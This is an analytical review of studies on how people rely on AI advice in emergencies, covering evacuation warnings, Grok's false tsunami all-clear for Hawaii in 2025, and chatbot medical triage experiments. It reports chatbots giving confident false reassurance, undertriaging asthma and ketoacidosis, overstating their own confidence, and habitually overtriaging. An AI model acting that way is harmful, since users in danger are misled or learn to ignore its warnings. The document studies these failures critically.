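Time pressure can make people rely on an AI less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) tested people on counting and spatial reasoning problems. It separately limited the time they had to reach a first answer and the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. People who had longer to consider the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

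These results fit together if people in a hurry tend to keep the first answer they have. They would then accept AI advice that is already on the screen, but wouldn't have time to reconsider an answer they had worked out themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do in an emergency because she has no idea herself gets the chatbot's answer first, so time pressure will probably make her more likely to follow it.

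*Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance, citing Swaroop and colleagues among others. That seems too strong, because Swaroop and colleagues had a null result in their first experiment, and Cao and colleagues found that time pressure reduced reliance. The paper's own test compared people who had one hour to build a web application with people who had four, and even one hour is more time than most emergencies allow.

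Recent work with experts also finds more reliance under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathologists gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 when they could take their time and 0.54 when they couldn't. Weight of advice doesn't show whether the extra reliance made them more accurate. Lay people might do worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with online workers on decisions about how to teach. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76% of the time. Neither group had a deadline, so we can only guess whether the gap would remain under time pressure.

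High stakes, another kind of pressure, may make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In a further experiment with 853 people, the researchers decided who received advice. Having money at stake made those who received advice more likely to override it and improved their accuracy, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without advice. That could be dangerous in an evacuation. Someone who admits that she doesn't know whether a wave is coming has a good reason to walk uphill, and she may lose that reason if a chatbot gives her a confident answer.

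Most of these participants were lay people in the relevant sense, but few had a deadline with consequences. People solving the alien puzzles had only a recommended pace. The simulated evacuation had a countdown, but anyone who failed to get out in time lost only the game. Robinette and colleagues' participants saw smoke, which is more frightening than a timer, but nobody told them how long they had. Giving people bad advice in a real fire would be unethical, so evidence on real emergencies has to come from outside such experiments.

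### How people respond to official warnings

Some of the evidence comes from decades of research on floods, hurricanes and other disasters. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry summarised much of it in their Protective Action Decision Model, which describes the steps between a warning and a response. People learn about a threat from their surroundings (such as smoke or shaking ground), other people's behaviour, and messages. They can use a message only if they receive it, notice it and understand it. Their response then depends on their beliefs about the threat, the actions open to them, and the sender of the warning.

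In the model, people try to settle a series of questions:

1. Is the threat real?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

When people can't answer one of these questions, they usually look for more information before acting. They ring relatives, switch on the television, check what the neighbours are doing and, increasingly, ask a chatbot. A chatbot can help or mislead at any step. A wrong answer about whether the threat is real does the most damage, because someone who believes there is no threat has no reason to ask the other questions.

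When a person loses little by leaving, it makes sense to double-check advice to stay, but not to put off leaving while confirming a warning, as some people do. After the chatbot advised the woman in the hotel to stay, the risk was 1.3%. If an equally reliable and independent source also advised staying, the risk would fall to about 0.07%, and she could safely stay. If the chatbot had instead told her to leave, a second source advising her to stay would only bring the risk back down to 20%, and she should still leave.

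If leaving is dangerous, a warning is worth confirming too. At a threshold of one third, a second opinion that contradicted the warning would change her decision from leaving to staying. In both cases the check has to be quick, because if it takes so long that she can no longer get out, the effect is the same as deciding to stay.

Earlier false alarms may make people slower to respond. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* cites work suggesting that many people who hear an alarm do nothing because they assume it is false. It also describes people still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. In 2001, announcements there told people who were leaving to return to their desks. People should have held that reassurance to a higher standard than an alarm.

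Studies have found mixed evidence on whether false alarms reduce people's trust in warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on decisions about the second. The results may differ because residents can follow a hurricane on the news for days and see that it nearly hit them, whereas a tornado warning with no tornado may just look like a mistake.

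An adviser that rightly recommends leaving at a 2% risk will raise a false alarm 49 times in 50, and people who judge it by outcomes may soon stop listening. It might keep more of their trust by stating the risk each time, so that they don't mistake a false alarm for an error.

### The Pacific tsunami of July 2025

On 29 July 2025, Hawaiian time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off the Russian coast set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. It was one of the first big tests of chatbots as sources of disaster information, and some gave dangerously wrong answers.

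*US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a report by the San Francisco news site SFGate reprinted in The Star, describes false answers from Grok, an xAI chatbot that users of the social network X can question by tagging it in a post. The authorities had issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2.43 p.m. Grok repeatedly told users that the authorities had cancelled the warning at 3.23 p.m. after data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. In fact the warning stayed in force until after 10.30 p.m., and the waves hadn't arrived when Grok declared the danger over. Four minutes after one of these false answers, Grok correctly told another user that the warning was active and people were evacuating.

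Grok's story would have sounded plausible to anyone who remembered the previous alert. IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off* reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a watch for Hawaii on 19 July, after another earthquake off the same coast, and cancelled it 39 minutes later because gauges showed no threat. Grok described a cancellation after 40 minutes, for much the same reason. It may have mixed up the two events, though the resemblance could be a coincidence.

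Users also complained about the AI summaries in Google's search results. One critic, who had triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to a search, called it "dangerously wrong". Google told SFGate that its search results update quickly as new information appears and that it was now showing a dedicated alert about the tsunami. Nobody counted the right answers, so we can't tell from the complaints or Grok's posts how often the systems were wrong.

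The waves turned out smaller than scientists had feared. CBS News (2025) reports that a gauge at Hilo recorded a height of 4.9 feet (about 1.5 metres) and water flooded car parks and boat harbours along the shore. The waves appeared to have peaked by about 10 p.m. The Star mentions no major damage, and there is no documented case of anyone getting hurt because of a chatbot. But a person who went down to a harbour that evening because Grok had called Hawaii safe could have been in danger.

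Official messages that day were much more open about uncertainty. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025), sent to Guam and nearby islands ten minutes after the earthquake, said that scientists were still evaluating the threat, gave the earliest time a wave could arrive (about five hours later), and told people to stay alert. At 9.50 p.m., the Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) acknowledged that the waves had been smaller than predicted but urged people to keep away from the coast until the Warning Center gave the all-clear.

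That last instruction is useful because lay people can easily apply it. Someone who can't judge a wave forecast can still check the Warning Center's website for the all-clear. Under the decision rule, reassurances most need checking, and in this emergency anyone with an internet connection could have checked Grok's in under a minute.

Social media was a less reliable place to check. AAP FactCheck's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (2025) found dozens of fake or mislabelled videos of huge waves there, some showing old disasters and others made with AI. People who scrolled through posts to confirm the threat could have seen both a Grok reply that they were safe and a video of a wave that never hit Hawaii.

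### When everyone asks the same adviser

Suppose 1,000 people on a threatened coast each ask an adviser whether to leave, and each answer has a 5% chance of wrongly telling them to stay. If they ask 1,000 different advisers whose mistakes are independent, on average 50 people will get the wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If they all ask one system that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are.

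Rescuers may cope with 50 people but not with 1,000. If boats can pick up 200 people, separate errors will almost never leave anyone stranded, but shared errors will strand 800 people in one emergency out of 20, an average of 40 people per emergency. The adviser is equally accurate in both cases.

When advisers share an error, people also lose the chance to correct each other. If the advisers erred separately, someone wrongly told to stay would see most of her neighbours walking uphill. She might well change her mind, since in the simulated evacuations a crowd going the other way reduced the share of people who followed an error-free robot from 75% to 45%. If the error were shared, she would see everyone else staying at home, which would make the bad advice look right. Suppose each adviser is wrong once in 20 times. Three members of a family who consulted independent advisers would all get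 the wrong answer only once in 8,000 times. If they consulted the same one, they would all get it once in 20 times, and their agreement would add no evidence that the advice was right, as in Goldman's example of an expert who merely echoes another.

Even correct advice can cause problems when everyone receives it at once. If a navigation app sends a whole town to the same clear road, that road will become congested.

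Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. Grok gave contradictory answers within four minutes, so some of its users got the right one. Different companies' systems may share errors if they draw on the same false web page or early news report. How strongly their errors correlate in a disaster is an open question that matters to anyone who uses one chatbot to check another.

One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can reach everyone. Grok's mistakes appeared in public posts, where other users spotted them and objected while the warning was still in force. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in thousands of private conversations, each user sees only her own conversation, and the developer may be the only one able to notice the mistake before the wave arrives.

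## Asking a chatbot in a medical emergency

A man alone with a sudden headache can't see what others facing the same danger do, as people on a threatened coast can. If he asks a chatbot, nobody else sees the answer.

The answer will help him only if he types the symptoms that matter, the chatbot identifies what they could mean and how urgent that is, and he then picks out the right advice and acts on it. Most tests cover only the chatbot's part.

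### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

The two headache conversations come from an experiment by Bean and colleagues, who recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online panel between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which included a bleed on the brain, a blood clot in the lung, gallstones and a common cold. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

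Three doctors had revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best option. Four other doctors, who didn't know that answer, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS site. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

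| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in chats with participants | Chose the right care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the people using the models but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, so a little under half of its answers included one. In every group, people tended to choose less urgent care than the case required.

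These results show that the chatbots added nothing to what people could find by searching, in a country where a search often leads to a good public health website. That isn't evidence that the chatbots did harm. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, says in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, an NPR report, that chatbot advice is substantially better than nothing. The experiment can't test his claim, because nobody in it had to manage without help. But most people who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine, so the control group is a fair comparison for many of them.

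### What people left out

Information is first lost between the patient and the chatbot. The models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did.

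CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a participant who asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones. The participant only had to copy them from the scenario, but a real patient has to notice them and put them into words, possibly while in severe pain. However, a real patient has felt the symptoms and may remember more about them than someone who has only read a description.

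Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which encouraged the chatbot to focus on stress. The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were irrelevant to the case. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details.

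In the two headache conversations, both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one it sent to emergency care wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, gave NPR a slightly different account, in which the person sent to hospital had called it the worst headache they had ever had, according to KIOS.

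Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistency. That criticism of GPT-4o seems a little unfair, because NICE tells clinicians to ask whether a headache came on suddenly. The advice the other participant received, to lie down in a dark room, was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which the doctors had listed as a relevant condition for this scenario. And a doctor who didn't know how the headache had started would have asked before giving that advice.

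### Suggestions that people didn't use

The second loss, between the chat and the final answer, was at least as large. About 69% of the chats mentioned a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers did. Even if every participant who named a relevant condition had learned of it from the chatbot, about half of those whose chatbot mentioned one would have left it out.

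They had to choose from a mixed list. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right. Someone who picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been right 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. (The comparison is rough, because they could also add ideas of their own.)

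Choosing the right care matters more than naming the condition. A man who goes to hospital because a chatbot told him to will be safe even if he forgets the words "subarachnoid haemorrhage". The loss was smaller for choosing care, where the models alone were right 56% of the time and participants overall 43%. But even if participants had copied the models' choices perfectly, they would have been wrong in 44% of cases. The models were much better at working out what might be wrong than how soon someone should see a doctor. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggested to the New York Times that this is because models learn mainly from medical textbooks and case reports, and much less from the open-ended decisions that doctors make.

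Participants had some sense of their own mistakes, since they were more confident on average when they had chosen the right care. They were worse at judging the chatbot. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, even though their own choices of care had been no better than the control group's. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

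### Tests without real users

Two common kinds of test would have missed these problems before release. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all on conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions related to a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The exam questions included every necessary fact, while many participants left some out.

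The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard, and for naming conditions the two were unrelated. If a developer published only exam scores and simulated conversations, readers would therefore learn very little about how people like them would fare, even if the developer reported its tests honestly.

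### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model tested in the study, and that newer models were significantly better at answering health questions and made fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. According to OpenAI figures reported by CNA, current ChatGPT models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. All three models in the experiment date from 2024, and a chatbot that asks how the headache started could prevent the first loss. Bean himself thinks the chatbot is partly responsible for finding the important symptoms. But a sixfold increase from a very low rate could still mean that most users aren't asked a question, and the data are OpenAI's own. Follow-up questions also don't directly prevent the second loss, when the chatbot makes the right suggestion and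 the user doesn't use it.

No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with lay people and the models of 2026. Researchers usually test recent models without patients. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 50 written cases to six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Tests like this can show that a model's medical judgement has improved, but Bean and colleagues' results suggest that users may get only part of the improvement.

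### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but also designed it to recommend how urgently users should see a clinician. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it and submitted their paper on 15 January, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*.

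*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 answers. For each answer, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

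The three physicians who set the standard accepted only one answer for half of the cases. Among these, ChatGPT Health did well with the middle levels of urgency, choosing correctly in 93.0% of the cases that could wait for weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within two days. For emergencies, only 31 of its 64 answers (48.4%) were right. In the other 33, it undertriaged the patient by recommending that they see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

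The 52% figure that appeared in headlines around the world comes from only two medical conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The table shows how many answers undertriaged each condition, calculated from the paper's results.

| Emergency | Symptoms and history only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
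| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

A test with only the asthma cases would have found an undertriage rate of 88%, and one with only the diabetes cases a rate of 16%. The 16 answers in each cell came from near-copies of the same patient, so they are strong evidence of how ChatGPT Health handled that patient but very weak evidence of how it would handle other emergencies. In an additional test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, none of its 128 answers undertriaged the patient. Adding those to the original 64 answers would lower the overall rate to 17%. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in everyday use, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

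The differences between conditions are more informative than the average. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known symptoms but missed one that was dangerous because of how it was likely to progress. Ashwin Ramaswamy said that in such cases it seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable" (Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a repost of an NBC News report). This matters a great deal if the patient takes the answer as permission to wait until tomorrow, though it might not matter much if he checked again every hour.

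### A warning sign, then a reason to ignore it

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was still wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly high. People in an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough.

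In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the result as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then discounted that sign because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and the patient was still speaking in full sentences, and it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When the patient gave only his symptoms, it described them as "not clearly life-threatening right now".

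Something similar happened with the diabetic patient, a 23-year-old man. ChatGPT Health correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but sometimes treated "mild" as a reason to wait, though only when it had his test results. Some of the answers said his potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) were fine, "which is reassuring". There were five such answers, all about one patient, so the pattern could be specific to his case, but it shows how extra information can support false reassurance as well as a correct warning.

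A clinician could have used these explanations to find the mistake, but a lay person might well be impressed that the chatbot noticed a subtle sign and weighed it against others, as a careful doctor would.

### Reassuring relatives and a missing banner

Two other results concern changes that a user cannot see. In cases where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of answers when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without such comments. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress the shift towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 changes were in that direction. Of the 32 changed answers that followed such a comment, 30 were still within the range the physicians accepted, and the comments had no significant effect in clear cases. This result is therefore a weaker reason for concern than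 the asthma result.

The results for suicidal users are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can show a banner offering help and a link to an American crisis line. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers if he gave only his symptoms, but in none if he added that his blood tests were normal, which had no bearing on the danger he was in. In a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, only four triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

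OpenAI welcomed the research but said it didn't reflect how people use the product. ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions, DHInsights reports, but the researchers sent one message and required one answer. In their paper, the researchers had already argued that real users would probably do no better, because the test cases were clearer and more complete than real messages. Both arguments are plausible, and this experiment can't show which effect is larger.

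The product has also changed since the published rate was measured, when it was about a week old. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records, in July 2026. Today's version might score higher or lower than the published rate.

### When the format changes the score

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection. The researchers suspected that the Mount Sinai test had caused some of the failures by instructing the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

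In their first study, the researchers tested five recent models on 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma case, they changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 rose from 4 runs to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when the models received ordinary patient messages without the exam rules.

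An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage. The researchers have withdrawn that as a general claim because a second study, using the original 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, suggested the opposite. They gave these vignettes to six models and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. The last column covers only the four asthma and diabetes vignettes.

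| Wording and form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the letter format made undertriage less common. With the patient's wording and a free answer, the rate was almost the same as Ramaswamy and colleagues had found, but the misses were less alarming than they might seem. In every one, the models had told the patient to be seen that day, but the scorers had classed the advice as "within 24–48 hours". The typical answer for the diabetic patient without test results was to check his glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or if he couldn't check them.

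About 60% of the free answers were conditional in this way. That is a sensible first reply if the patient does what it asks. A man who tests his ketones and finds them high will go to the right place, as will one who has no test strips but reads the whole sentence. But a conditional answer leaves part of the decision to the patient, who may remember "be seen today" and forget the rest. Hua and colleagues recommend a single clear action for this reason. Only 37% of the free answers asked the patient a direct question. The experiment stopped after one reply, so it couldn't show how the models would have used the information they requested.

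Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that 51.6% is not a stable measure. But their results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they didn't test it; it was unavailable where they work. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the scorers read it. And the models did poorly on the asthma case without test results in every format. Even with the original test, where the six models did best, they sent that patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs.

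The right answer to that case may be open to dispute. A physician on the team with experience in emergency departments and telephone triage thought that advice to see a doctor urgently was appropriate for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, but the three Mount Sinai physicians had judged that he needed to go to the emergency department at once. If doctors with the complete case in front of them disagree, a lay person can hardly be expected to see that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

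### Confident misses in psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots did much better with psychiatric emergencies. The study used 112 cases, a quarter of them emergencies, covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The chatbots then chose one of four levels of urgency and rated their own confidence.

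They missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending care within 24–48 hours. Because there were so few different cases, the true miss rate for cases like these could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. When the researchers used the judgement of 50 clinicians as the standard instead, the miss rate was 8.1%.

The chatbots' confidence ratings would have given users no warning that an answer was wrong. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of all answers and in all 23 of the missed emergencies. Only 53% of all answers matched the right level of urgency, so at most about 56% of the high-confidence answers could have been right, even if all the others were wrong.

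The reasons the chatbots gave in the cases they missed resemble those in the asthma case. They often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect himself, but justified waiting on the grounds that he had no active intention to kill himself or wasn't currently violent. The absence of one standard danger sign doesn't cancel out another danger, but the argument sounds reasonable, and a frightened relative may want to believe it.

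The study is also relevant to OpenAI's claim that newer models are better. The researchers could compare an older version with a newer one in four families of models. The newer version recognised more emergencies in two families, fewer in one and the same number in the other, and all the differences were small. OpenAI's pair, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, could not show an improvement because both recognised every emergency.

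The study gave the chatbots an easier test than lay people would in a real emergency. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every relevant fact, and few people in a crisis would write anything like it. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, and the company paid for the clinicians' ratings. But the study included models from eight competing developers, and its main finding about confidence isn't favorable to any of them.

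### The cost of sending everyone to a doctor

Of the 786 wrong answers in the psychiatric test, 763 erred in the safer direction by overtriage, which means rating a case as more urgent than it was. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overtriage the most, which suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in how readily they rated a case as urgent.

Other studies find the same tendency. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, 88% of the models' errors overstated the urgency. With an ordinary prompt, the models recognised both emergencies in the test every time but recommended self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it was enough. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home, though mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, and sent none of them to the emergency department. As in the tsunami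 example, a good adviser should sometimes overtriage.

It also makes the advice less informative. If a chatbot tells 86.6% of people who could look after themselves to see a professional, people who need one can be at most 1.15 times as likely to get that advice, so getting it hardly changes the odds that a user needs one. The instruction to go at once is still informative. In the psychiatric test, a little under two thirds of the patients whom the chatbots sent for immediate help were emergencies, compared with a quarter of all the cases. A chatbot can reduce false alarms by working through the guidelines that telephone nurses use, as *ALLMTS* (2026) does, but users of an ordinary chatbot will still get them.

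Chatbots can overestimate how urgent a medical problem is while the people using them still underestimate it. Bean and colleagues' participants chose care that was too mild, even though two of the three chatbots seemed, if anything, to push them slightly towards more urgent care. Someone who has learned that chatbots always say "see a doctor" may ignore that advice in a real emergency. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard who studies AI, discourages people from using chatbots to decide how urgent an emergency is, but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards (KIOS).

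### What the user could have noticed

People could spot some of these failures without medical knowledge. In the study by Bean and colleagues, one chatbot gave a participant in Britain part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, recommended the Australian emergency number.

The man with the headache can't know which symptom he forgot to mention, but he can notice when the chatbot gives a diagnosis without asking him any questions. If he typed one line, the diagnosis is based only on that line. Participants found it hard to pick the right condition from a list of possible causes, but he only has to notice whether the list includes a dangerous one. If it includes a bleed on the brain and nothing in the chatbot's answer rules that out, he has enough reason to go to hospital, even if a migraine is much more likely.

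The asthma patient couldn't have known that a slightly raised carbon dioxide level was a bad sign, and the word "mildly" would have made it sound harmless. But he could have noticed that "not clearly life-threatening" meant only that the chatbot hadn't established that there was an emergency. Because he had much more to lose by staying at home than by going, he needed it to rule one out. Lay people can learn to notice this difference, but no experiment has tested whether they do so while struggling to breathe.

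One participant in Bean and colleagues' study checked the chatbot more cleverly, by holding back some information and later using it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. If a chatbot names a condition and correctly predicts another symptom that the user hasn't mentioned, that is evidence for its answer. But withholding facts makes the first answer worse, so this is a poor idea when help is urgent.

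Users could not have detected the remaining failures from a single conversation. A woman whose chatbot shows no crisis banner doesn't know that one should have appeared, and a man who tells the chatbot that his sister said it was probably nothing can't see the answer he would have got without her remark.

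## Designs and rules meant to improve reliance

Even if users can't spot a chatbot's mistake, designers may be able to protect them by slowing them down, wording the answer differently or leaving them less to judge. Many such designs make people less likely to follow any advice, good or bad, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. In an emergency, this helps when the advice is to stay at home but does harm when the advice is to leave. Most experiments treat overreliance and underreliance as equally bad.

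### Making people think first

Doctors often make diagnostic errors because they reason hastily, not because they lack knowledge. Medicine therefore uses routines called cognitive forcing functions to interrupt quick judgements, such as checklists, a pause before the diagnosis, or a request to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these routines to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely work through each explanation an AI gives, and instead follow or ignore its advice based on a general impression of the AI.

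They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. The researchers made others think first in one of three ways:

- they had to click a button to see the advice;
- they had to decide alone, and could change their answer after seeing the advice;
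- they had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

Participants in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice immediately, but they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that wants to please its users has a reason to avoid those designs. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

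Kokje, Lermer and colleagues counted both overreliance and underreliance in experiments where people in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026). The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so for about 27% of the pairs. They tended to follow the answers they asked for. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the AI's answer.

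In another experiment, 86 participants judged each pair on their own and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that separating judgement from advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, however, overreliance rose and underreliance fell if we count every pair, including those where the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake. The table converts the published shares into rates.

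| | Verdict shown with the photographs | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

In about two thirds of the 38%, the pair had also fooled the person, so no contradiction prompted a second look. When a verdict did contradict their own answer, participants judged it fairly well, switching to 59% of right verdicts and 16% of wrong ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2. The difference in final accuracy between the designs was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only three wrong verdicts under each design. Deciding again added little time, because it was needed on only about 15% of the pairs.

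Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice made overreliance worse. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted from 15 student records who would graduate and who drop out. A simulated AI got 11 of the 15 right. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high among people who decided first. They also took longer, 16.4 minutes on average against 13.8. They agreed with the AI slightly more often overall (p = 0.06), so there is no sign that they had become too sceptical, though the paper gives no separate figure for underreliance.

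Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a choice were more open to the AI's advice. The effect might also be specific to these records, since everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and nobody earned more for being right. But the result fits poorly with the idea that deciding first reliably protects people. Xu and colleagues found that deciding first made no difference to people's final accuracy in judging skin conditions. The most encouraging result comes from Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, where people working against a timer accepted poor advice less often if they had answered first.

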